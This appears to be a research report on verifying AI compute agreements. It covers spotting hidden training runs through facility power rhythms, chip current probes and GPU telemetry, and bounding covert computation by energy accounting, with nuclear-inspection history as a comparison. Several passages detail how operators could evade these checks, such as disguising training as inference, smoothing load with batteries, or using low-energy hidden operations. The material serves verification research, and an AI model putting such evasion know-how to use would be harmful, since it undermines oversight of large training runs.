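Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on a simulated facility. Their method found at least 96 percent of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They have not yet been able to test it on a real facility.

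### Why training has a rhythm

In each step of ordinary large-scale training, the chips run at close to full power while they compute and draw less while they exchange results. No chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished, so their power rises and falls together, typically about once a second.

Kimpson and colleagues took their description of this cycle from a 2025 model that Ko and Zhu built to study grid stability. In that model, computing takes 55 to 80 percent of each step, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. Real swings can be larger. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that big clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second. The swings can also be slower. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large jobs on H100 chips in which they repeated at intervals of one second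 to a few tens of seconds.

A meter outside the building can pick up the rhythm because the chips keep time with each other. Suppose that each of 10,000 chips varies its power by 300 watts:

- all in step: 10,000 × 300 W = 3 MW
- each at random times: √10,000 × 300 W = 30 kW

The synchronized swing is 100 times as large, because random ups and downs mostly cancel.

Measurements on small clusters fit this pattern. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues recorded the power of 8 to 64 H100 GPUs ten times a second at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. The GPUs were fine-tuning a language model, which means training a finished model further. The power fluctuations were consistent with synchronized steps, and their size grew in proportion to the number of servers. They would have grown much more slowly if the GPUs had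 fluctuated independently.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 1,788 fine-tuning runs on up to four GPUs each for *LLM-PowerTrace* and found shorter cycles inside longer ones. Each model update consisted of several smaller rounds of computing, and power dropped at regular intervals when the run saved a copy of its work.

The rhythm in power draw might also help a verifier tell that two sites are running the same training job. When one job runs on several campuses, the power at each follows the same cycle, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026). The match would probably be looser with a method such as DiLoCo, in which the sites exchange results only once in hundreds of steps.

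### Why inference is less regular

During inference, the chips' power depends on when customers send requests and how long the answers are. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that a GPU uses 80 to 90 percent of its rated power when reading a prompt and 40 to 60 percent when writing the answer. Servers add new requests as old ones finish, so a GPU is often reading and writing at once, in changing proportions. In the paper's measurements, GPU power rose and fell with the number of requests in progress.

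A server draws steadier power when it is busy. When Vercellino and colleagues sent more and more requests to a four-GPU server, its power leveled off at about 2.8 kilowatts.

Inference can also draw power in a repeating pattern. Wang and colleagues saw this when they kept a fixed number of requests in progress. The requests started together and finished at about the same time, then the next batch began, so the pattern repeated with each batch. Customers' requests are unlikely to be this synchronized, but a company that runs a long list of prompts overnight might produce a similar pattern.

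### Following a rhythm that drifts

One way to look for training is to measure how strongly the power swings at each frequency over several minutes, then check for a peak. This works if the run keeps a steady pace, but an overheating chip or a congested network can slow it for anything from seconds to hours. The peak then spreads over many frequencies and can't be distinguished from the background.

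Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a Viterbi tracker, a method that researchers developed for sonar and later used to search for gravitational waves. It follows a frequency as it drifts:

1. Divide a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz (cycles per second).
3. Divide each strength by the median for that frame and take the natural logarithm. The result, the contrast, is high for a frequency that stands out.
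4. Choose one frequency in each frame so that the total contrast is as high as possible, after subtracting a penalty for every change of frequency between frames.
5. Divide by the number of frames to get the score.

As a formula:

V = (1 ÷ N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here V is the score, N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, and L is its contrast. The penalty λ is 1 for each move to a neighboring frequency. There are about 10^49 possible paths through the frames, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

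Imagine a training run whose rhythm is five times as strong as the median in every frame, and which drifts by a total of 12 positions in five minutes:

- contrast in each frame: ln 5 ≈ 1.61
- score: (36 × 1.61 − 12) ÷ 36 ≈ 1.28

During inference, no frequency stands out for long, so even the best path only connects chance peaks. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91 that Kimpson and colleagues set. One percent of the recordings without a large training run exceeded that level.

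The simulated facility ran one large job, which used 90 percent of the computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs that shared the rest. The large job was either training or inference, so the tracker had to detect a large training run at a site where some training was always going on.

When the rhythm was steady, the tracker detected all 200 large training runs, and a simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent. With a typical drift of 0.4 Hz, the tracker still detected all of them, but the simpler test detected only 23 percent. The 96 percent figure comes from the most extreme drift, 1.5 Hz.

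### How good the meter has to be

A meter that averages power over a full second adds up one whole cycle of a once-a-second rhythm each time, so every reading is about the same. The share of a swing that survives averaging is:

share remaining = |sin(π × f × τ) ÷ (π × f × τ)|

where f is the frequency in hertz and τ is the averaging time in seconds. For a 1 Hz rhythm, averaging over half a second leaves 64 percent of the swing, and averaging over a full second leaves nothing. In the simulation, the tracker detected 94 percent of runs with half-second averaging and 32 percent with one-second averaging.

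The meter must also take readings often enough. Detection stayed near 100 percent at two readings a second (2 Hz), fell to 33 percent at one reading a second, and was no better than chance at one every two seconds. A real meter may need to sample faster than 2 Hz, because many meters filter out frequencies above half their sampling rate. Such a meter would need to sample at about 3.4 Hz to cover frequencies up to 1.7 Hz.

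These requirements are modest for an electrical instrument, but ordinary billing data is far too coarse to meet them. A 15-minute reading from a large customer's meter in Texas combines about 900 one-second cycles into one number, and a monthly bill combines about 2.6 million. No analysis could recover the rhythm from either, or from the yearly totals that European data centers report.

A facility meter also misses the fastest power changes at the chips. A GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but its power supply smooths the fastest changes, so a whole facility takes at least about 50 milliseconds to change its load, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). A one-second rhythm is slow enough to still reach the meter.

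### Watching for a day, and what hiding costs

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent sounds low, but there are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so an honest operator would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results of many recordings before accusing anyone. They compared each score with 5,000 simulated recordings that contained no large training run, and called the share of those that scored at least as high p. Then they calculated:

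evidence = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A recording with a typical score (p = 0.5) gives 0.71. One that only 1 percent of the comparison recordings match gives 5, and one that beats all 5,000 gives about 35. The test multiplies these numbers together as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two recordings that beat all 5,000 are enough to raise the alarm, since 35 × 35 is about 1,200. At an honest site, most of the numbers are below 1, so the product tends to shrink. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the test raised three false alarms.

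Kimpson and colleagues also tested the tracker against operators who knew how it worked and tried to hide from it. It still detected at least 95 percent of runs in 43 of the 46 settings. The most successful approach hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but the day-long test still caught 87 percent of those runs. Watching for longer would not have caught many more, because the evidence did not grow over time in 25 of the 200 simulated runs.

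Hiding also made training less efficient. In an experiment with a very small language model, the most successful method of hiding needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. Another needed 267 percent more, and the test still caught all of its runs within six hours. A 93 percent penalty would raise the number of H100-equivalents needed for the earlier example, a 100-day run of 10^26 operations, from 14,600 to about 28,000. The extra chips would be expensive, but 28,000 is far fewer than the 199,000 at Google's Omaha site. The penalty for a model thousands of times larger is unknown.

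### Sensors on single chips

Other researchers have measured real chips, one or a few at a time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, such as scientific computing. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model.

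Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A detector prepared for some disguises, but not the one being tested, caught at least 99 percent of recordings for three of them and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. An additional check raised the last figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

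Nvidia's chips can also report their own power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second on nine GPU models. They identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, though this fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest disguised cases. Their method needs no extra equipment and doesn't reveal the model or its data. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a verifier could trust them only if the hardware protected them from tampering.

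The detector's false-alarm rate was about 3 percent. At a site with 100,000 chips that only serves customers, about 3,000 might look like they were training at any moment. A verifier would have to look for large groups of chips that kept triggering the detector for days. Even that could mislead if all the chips ran the same inference program and the detector wrongly classified it as training.

Another approach is to check whether a chip is doing what its operator has declared. In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The detector learned only the current patterns of the declared work (reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle) and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training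 hidden among inference on the test day, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

| Study | Sensor and position | Who or what the verifier must trust | Sample | Result without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power meter on the facility's supply | Its own sealed meter | 200 simulated five-minute recordings with a large training run and 200 without | At least 96% of runs detected, 1% false alarms |
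| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip's power cable | Its own probe | 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from inside the chip | The operator, unless the chip prevents tampering | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy, 3% false alarms |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one chip's power cable | Its own probe and the recordings of declared work | 23.4 hours on one chip | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged, one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

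The last result is less certain than it looks, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and ran declared inference for less than half an hour. That is too little inference time to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as six an hour during inference.

An alarm from Kimpson's detector also indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. The alarm was on almost all the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask for an explanation but doesn't by itself prove a violation.

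The method depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it. When the recordings covered only a few minutes of one day, the detector falsely flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Other flaws in the recordings made the detector miss hidden training, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the operator is honest. Kimpson recommends that the verifier watch the recordings being made, spread them over several days, and regularly test the detector with known training.

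It isn't clear how well a detector from one laboratory works elsewhere. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* found that a detector trained on Llama models also recognized Qwen training. But when Kimpson tried the version of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector built to handle disguises, it labeled every recording of declared prompt-reading as training, so a company that did nothing wrong would have failed the test continuously.

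Probes on chips are also harder to install than a facility meter. A site with 100,000 chips might need 100,000 probes, while one or a few meters could measure its incoming power.

### Other work with the same rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues point out that their tracker detects a regular cycle but not its cause. They simulated five loads that cycled like training but trained no model, including an ordinary program that repeated the same calculation, requests that arrived in regular pulses, and a cycling power controller. Three detectors more elaborate than the tracker labeled each of the five as training at least 97 percent of the time. These loads were meant to resemble training, so an ordinary site would have a far lower rate of false alarms. But the 1 percent rate also comes from a simulation, and nobody knows which figure is closer to a real site's rate.

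At least one such cycle occurs in real hardware. On an Nvidia A100, the team measured a rhythm from the chip's power management at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, within the range that the tracker searches. This rhythm should matter less in a large facility, because the chips' controllers are not synchronized. A verifier could measure each site's background rhythms in advance and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with known interference. The verifier would need access to the site and some assurance that no large run is under way during the measurement.

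Permitted training is a more common source of confusion. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) describes how a campus may run many near-identical jobs at once, and all of them may be too small for a legal threshold to apply. A verifier could not work out the size of each job from the rhythms in the power draw, and would have to measure energy separately to bound the computation.

The tracker may also miss some large runs that nobody is trying to hide. It searches for cycles no longer than about three seconds, and some of the measured H100 jobs had much slower ones. A verifier could search for slower cycles by using longer frames. Reinforcement learning is probably harder to recognize too, since so much of it can be inference.

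### Missing measurements and batteries

Ko and Zhu could not check their model in detail against a real facility because companies keep the measurements private. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* finds the same problem across the field, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also relies on typical load shapes for lack of real data. The simulated inference workload is even less certain, since Kimpson and colleagues had to design it themselves and have not compared it with measurements.

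The single-chip experiments can't fill this gap, because a chip training a model alone doesn't exchange results with other chips. On one A100, the training rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4 percent, compared with the 30 percent drop in the simulated facility. The 64-GPU measurements are closer to a large training run, but such a run uses hundreds or thousands of times as many chips.

A large site may smooth out the regular power swings of training before anyone measures them. Utilities dislike sudden swings because they can disturb the voltage and set off oscillations in the grid. Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, now limits a facility's power swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. A 100 MW training job whose power fell by 30 percent once a second would probably exceed that limit. The operator could comply by installing batteries or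 similar equipment, and *EasyRider* proposes hardware for this purpose.

Enough battery storage would make the load look flat from the grid, hiding the rhythm of training whether or not the operator intended to. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either would work with a few meters if the batteries were beside the building or at the end of each row. If they were inside the racks, the verifier would need meters there too.

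## How much hidden computation an energy reading leaves possible

Batteries can smooth out the rhythm of a training run's power draw, but over a month they can't supply energy that the site never took in. A verifier could therefore ignore the rhythm, add up the energy, and compare the total with the work the operator declares. Baker and colleagues call this "compute accounting." If the declared work accounted for nearly all of the computing, too little would be left for a large secret run.

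The hard part is converting energy into operations. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that there is no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is computing from physical measurements. They thought a reading might only narrow the answer to a "menu of options," such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was doing inference. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work a reading leaves possible. For Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, that undeclared work could equal 116 percent of the chip's capacity in the worst case.

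### Why one reading fits many amounts of work

A chip's power follows a simple formula:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip draws when it isn't computing. Engineers measure the energy of a single operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip that does a trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each uses 1 watt for them.

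Suppose a meter reads 300 watts and overhead uses 80 watts, which leaves 220 watts for computing. The same reading is consistent with a chip doing 200 trillion operations per second at 1.10 pJ per operation, or about 100 trillion at 2.19 pJ.

Energy per operation varies because a chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and some calculations switch more of them than others. Multiplying zeros, for example, switches very few. Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI, on one A100 in 60 combinations of number format, input values and memory use:

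| What varies | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit to 32-bit | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 |
| Where in memory the numbers come from | 1.04 |
| Clock speed and voltage | about 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

Independent work supports the second row. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) found that an A100 could draw up to 67 percent more power for the same multiplication when only the values changed. The chip also ran about 4 percent slower with the values that drew more power, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), so each operation took about 74 percent more energy.

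Across all 60 combinations, energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation, a 25-fold difference. Most of this difference comes from the number format, which Kimpson and colleagues assume the verifier can check. For declared work in a 16-bit format, the range narrows to 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

### The energy limit and the time limit

Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the verifier can trust its meter and confirm that the declared work ran. The chip could still have done other work as well. They define β (beta) as the largest amount of undeclared computation that the energy reading can't rule out, expressed as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format.

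Energy sets one limit on β. An honest operator's declared work might have been expensive, so the verifier has to accept any reading up to the highest honest one. If the work was actually cheap, the difference could have powered something else:

unexplained energy = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + uncertainty in the overhead

Dividing this by the lowest possible energy per hidden operation gives the largest number of hidden operations. If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, the limit as a fraction of capacity is a straight line:

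energy limit = s × h + b

The slope s is the spread in the energy used per declared operation, divided by the lowest energy a hidden operation could use. The intercept b is the uncertainty in the overhead, divided by the power the chip would draw if it ran hidden operations of that lowest energy at its full rate for the declared format.

Time sets the other limit. Hidden work can use only the share of the chip's time that the declared work leaves free, which is 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a number format in which the chip is γ (gamma) times as fast, then:

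time limit = (1 − h) × γ

For any given h, β is the smaller of the two limits. More declared work leaves more energy unexplained but less time free, so β is largest where the limits are equal. Setting s × h + b equal to (1 − h) × γ gives:

h at the maximum = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ)

maximum β = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

These two formulas apply as long as b is smaller than γ.

### The A100's numbers

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit ones, so γ is 2. Kimpson and colleagues estimated the minimum energy of a hidden operation by adding known amounts of 8-bit multiplication to a fixed task and measuring how much the energy rose. They got about 0.53 pJ per operation and used the lower end of the margin of error, 0.51 pJ.

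The idle chip drew anywhere from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, depending on what it had been doing just before. With a 5 percent allowance for measurement error at each end, the overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts. So:

- slope: (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14
- intercept: 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26
- declared use at the maximum: (2 − 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42
- maximum β: 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

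The same result can be stated in watts. At 42 percent of capacity, the declared work could need as little as 144 watts or as much as 287. Adding the uncertain overhead to that gap leaves about 184 watts unexplained, enough for 361 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1.16 times 312 trillion.

β can exceed 1 because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the 58 percent of its time that is free, it can do 8-bit work equal to 116 percent of its 16-bit capacity. A β above 1 means that the meter is very weak evidence, because a chip that is busy only 42 percent of the time and one that also does hidden work in all its remaining time could give the same reading.

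The operator chooses how much work to declare, so the verifier has to plan for the maximum. An agreement could limit that choice by requiring declared work to fill at least 90 percent of each chip's capacity. β could then be no more than 0.2, because little time would be left for hidden work. But honest companies would have to keep their chips much busier than many do now.

### How realistic the worst case is

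The figure of 1.16 assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time. Nobody has shown that this is possible on one chip. In a test on another A100, Kimpson and colleagues ran undeclared work equal to 0.41 of capacity while keeping the total energy within the range of a run without undeclared work. The declared work used 21.6 percent of capacity, and at that level the formula allows a β of 0.72. The true maximum for their A100s is therefore probably between 0.41 and 1.16.

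Each hidden operation in the demonstration used 0.54 pJ, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which produces no useful result. The test shows that the meter can miss many operations, but it doesn't show that the meter would miss as many operations of useful training.

Other assumptions also lower the maximum. It falls to 0.91 with the speeds the team's programs reached instead of those Nvidia advertises. It falls to 0.66 if the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable because they don't think anyone could train a leading model with 8-bit integers. The 16-bit assumption may not hold in the future. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) built 8-bit integers into the training of a small language model from the start. Newer chips also offer an 8-bit floating-point format, which Epoch AI believes most of the largest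 training runs already use.

### Re-running the declared work

A verifier can learn much more by repeating some of the declared work. The operator keeps records of what its chips did, and the verifier reruns a random sample on computers that both sides trust. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest taking two consecutive saved copies of the model and checking that the declared data and code turn the first into the second. For inference, the verifier can rerun a sample of the prompts.

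A small sample is enough to catch widespread lying. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the example of an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand. Checking 3,200 records would catch the operator about 96 percent of the time, whether it had a million records or a billion.

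The verifier also has to decide what counts as a match. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips and programs use different orders. *DiFR* (2025) concludes that verifiers will still need statistical comparisons when operators use varied hardware and software. Cankaya got exact matches for most of the tested language models by recording the chip type, the model's weights, the software versions, how the work was split among chips, and how many requests the chip handled at once. The method covers only inference. Training includes steps in which the order of addition can change from run to run, although developers can avoid them. Donaghy and colleagues avoided them in training their small model, which slowed training somewhat. Anyone can now replay a single step of that training on an ordinary computer and compare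 every bit.

Re-running the declared work shows that it gives the declared result, but not that the chips did nothing else. An operator might also exaggerate its declared work to explain energy used for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate declarations and for code with steps that serve no purpose, and they expect such steps to be harder to find. Secrecy is another obstacle, because the trusted computers would handle a company's models and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the sensitivity of this information in some possible futures to that of nuclear weapon locations.

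### From 1.16 to 0.059

Re-running helps the energy calculation mainly by letting the verifier measure how much energy the declared work uses. The measurement requires the same kind of chip, so Cankaya's software, which can reproduce a GPU's results on ordinary processors, would not help. Kimpson and colleagues found that four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 percent. They assumed that re-running would reduce the uncertainty from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ per declared operation, which lowers the maximum β to 0.34. With an uncertainty of 0.2 pJ, which might be more realistic for chips from different makers, the maximum β would be 0.54.

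The table shows how β falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row includes the conditions above it. The last column applies β to a site with the capacity of Google's Omaha campus, assuming its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed. Omaha's chips aren't A100s, so the column only gives a sense of scale.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Maximum β | Days for hidden work to reach 10^26 operations |
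|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 5 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 17 |
| Hidden operations cost at least 2.53 pJ each | 0.071 | 83 |
| The chip was in use the whole time, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 | 100 |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can measure yet. A chip's voltage, and so its energy per operation, changes with its clock speed, but a power meter doesn't show that speed. Without it, re-running achieves almost nothing and β stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed from the chip's radio emissions, but this is still an idea for future research.

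The third row is an assumption about the operator. Kimpson and colleagues measured two 8-bit versions of a block from a real language model working on real text, and the more efficient one used about five times as much energy per operation as the 0.51 pJ floor. That is a more sensible figure for useful work, but they don't claim that all useful work takes that much energy. Using it in the formula would lower β from 1.16 to about 0.40, even without any re-running.

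Even under the tightest bound, a site as large as Omaha could hide a run above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Large plutonium plants pose a similar problem, because a 1 percent measurement error there amounts to many bombs' worth of material. At a site one-tenth the size of Omaha, the same hidden share of computation would take about 1,000 days to reach the threshold, so energy accounting could be much more useful there.

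### One chip and its built-in meter

The A100 figures come from individual chips of one model. Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the formula for a whole facility, where the operator could spread declared work unevenly among thousands of chips. Newer chips could also have a higher maximum. If γ were 4.4, as Nesov estimates for the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds of Nvidia's Rubin, and the other A100 numbers stayed the same, the maximum would be about 1.6.

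The team couldn't control the clock speed, which stayed within 3 percent of its usual value during the main measurements. The factor of 1.5 for voltage therefore comes from general chip physics, and the measured range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ mostly excludes the effect of voltage. An operator that could change the clock speed might have a wider range, so 1.16 could be too low as a worst case, even though the other assumptions behind it favor the operator.

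The energy readings came from a counter inside the chip, and Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's counter. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang and Adámek, 2023) found that the power readings on A100 and H100 chips cover only 25 percent of the running time. It isn't clear whether the energy counter has the same gaps. A verifier would avoid this problem by using its own meter outside the chip, but that meter would also record energy used for cooling and power conversion, which would make the overhead more uncertain.

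### Recognizing training and counting operations

These results are consistent with those of the frequency tracker, which found at least 96 percent of unconcealed training runs in simulation, because the two methods measure different things. The tracker detects a repeating pattern, which is evidence of what kind of work is running. The energy calculation estimates how much work ran from total energy alone, so it can give the same result for two runs with very different patterns.

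A clear rhythm doesn't reveal the number of operations either. Two training runs could have the same cycle and use the same power even if one did twice as many operations, because its numbers took less energy to multiply. Kimpson's single-chip detector has a similar limit, since it raised an alarm even when a program ran the training computations but discarded every change to the model.

The assumptions about the operator also differ, since β describes the worst an operator could do without exceeding an honest energy total. A verifier could use both methods on the same meter readings, and hidden work that kept the energy total within bounds might still have a rhythm the tracker could find. Kimpson and colleagues expect the full record of power over time to limit hidden work more than the total does, but they haven't calculated by how much.

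## Finding facilities that nobody has declared

A verifier can put power meters only on sites it knows about. An operator could hide a large training run by following every rule at its declared data centers and training somewhere else, so the verifier also has to search for undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of secret runs at declared sites but find only 30 percent of undeclared sites. An operator that knew these odds would build an undeclared site and face about a 30 percent chance of getting caught.

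Nuclear inspectors also have trouble finding what nobody has declared. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that governments could verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, but that undeclared weapons and material could exist elsewhere. For part of the 1950s, electricity use was a good clue to secret nuclear work.

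### A photograph of the Urals power grid

In August 1958, Charles Reeves, who worked in the CIA's nuclear energy division, found a photograph in a popular Soviet magazine. It showed the control room in Sverdlovsk where dispatchers ran the Urals power grid, with a diagram of the network on the wall. Reeves had once run Boston's grid from a similar room. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, his colleague Lowenhaupt describes how Reeves used the photograph to work out how much electricity the region's nuclear sites received.

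The Soviet Union then enriched uranium by **gaseous diffusion**. Pumps pushed uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and slightly more of the lighter uranium-235 passed through each one. A plant's output was proportional to the electricity it used, so anyone who knew its power supply could estimate how much bomb material it could make.

Censors had covered the names and meters on the diagram. Reeves recognized one panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm because its transmission lines were connected in a pattern shown in a Soviet trade journal. Starting from that station, he compared the dots on two other panels with the number of generators that British visitors had seen at those plants. He also used more than 100 items from the Soviet press, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons. One book mentioned a 102-mile power line to Sverdlovsk,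 but when Reeves measured that distance along the railroad, it led to the enrichment plant in Verkh-Neyvinsk instead.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated the plant's supply at 1,000 MW, give or take 15 percent. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and the images showed that the estimate was only about 10 percent too high.

The CIA already knew or suspected where these nuclear sites were, so Reeves was mainly measuring them. But the diagram also showed that each nuclear complex had a large substation that no nearby city needed, a clue that could help in a search. One complex, in the north, was a mystery at the time, and it turned out that the Soviet Union made and stored nuclear weapons there.

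### How centrifuges removed the clue

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amount of uranium and how far a plant enriches it. Gaseous diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. A modern gas centrifuge, which spins the gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, takes about 50. Applying these figures to Reeves's estimate:

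- energy used in a year: 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours
- enrichment by diffusion: 8.76 billion ÷ 2,500 ≈ 3.5 million SWU
- power needed for the same enrichment with centrifuges: 3.5 million × 50 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 20,000 kilowatts, or 20 MW

Reeves's margin of error was 150 MW in either direction, so his method could easily have missed a 20 MW plant.

Centrifuges also made small plants practical. Diffusion needs a very long chain of stages to reach weapons grade; the Portsmouth plant in Ohio had about 4,000, in three enormous buildings. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) describes a centrifuge plant that could make about one bomb's worth of uranium a year. It would cover 500 square meters and use about 200 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket.

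American officials anticipated this. An early study, declassified and published by the National Security Archive (2022), warned that a small secret centrifuge plant would need only about 3 MW. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) contrasts such plants with the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), writes that in 1945 Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, while by the 1960s a single diesel generator could run a plant that made enough uranium for a bomb a year.

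Heat, like electricity use, became a less useful sign of uranium enrichment. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, found that activity inside the Portsmouth buildings typically warmed their roofs by 10 to 15°C, enough to be visible in satellite images with 120-meter pixels. Bernstein thought the method could monitor five diffusion plants but that centrifuge plants were too small and cool. If that is right, the method can't monitor any enrichment plant now operating, because they all use centrifuges.

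### Searching for what the plant needs

*Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp, 2008) states that no publicly known method could detect a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometers away. From above, the plant looks like an ordinary industrial building. Most of its pipes are below atmospheric pressure, so a leak draws air in and releases very little uranium.

Kemp proposed looking instead for the factory that supplies the plant. Centrifuges need uranium hexafluoride gas, and the factories that produce it operate at higher pressure than the centrifuges and leak a little. The gas reacts with moist air to form a dust that does not occur in nature. Using leak rates from an American factory of the 1960s, Kemp calculated that a small factory would release about 10 grams of the gas a day. Two or three hundred kilometers downwind, the dust would make up about one part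 per billion of the particles in city air. Nobody had shown that an instrument could reliably detect it at that concentration. Eight years later, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) concluded that nobody had yet deployed a robust detection system and that countermeasures would probably make other methods necessary in the long run.

Plutonium production is easier to find, Kemp explains in MIT News' *Explained*, because nearly all plutonium comes from reactors, which give off a lot of heat. A reactor releases roughly one megawatt-day of heat for each gram of plutonium it makes, so one producing 8 kg a year gives off an average of about 22 MW. Better engineering can't reduce that heat much, because it comes from the same nuclear reactions that make the plutonium. In a diffusion plant, by contrast, most of the electricity went into running pumps, which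 a better process could do without.

Centrifuge plants have become known more often through people than through instruments. An Iranian opposition group revealed the location of the Natanz plant in 2002. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon, a nuclear site that had been monitored by satellite for decades.

### What shrinks as AI improves

Computing is more like enrichment than plutonium production in this respect. Physics sets a minimum energy for computation too, but today's chips use far more than that, so they could become much more efficient. At 40 percent utilization, 10^26 operations take about 51 gigawatt-hours of IT energy on Nvidia's H100 chips and about 29 on the newer GB200s.

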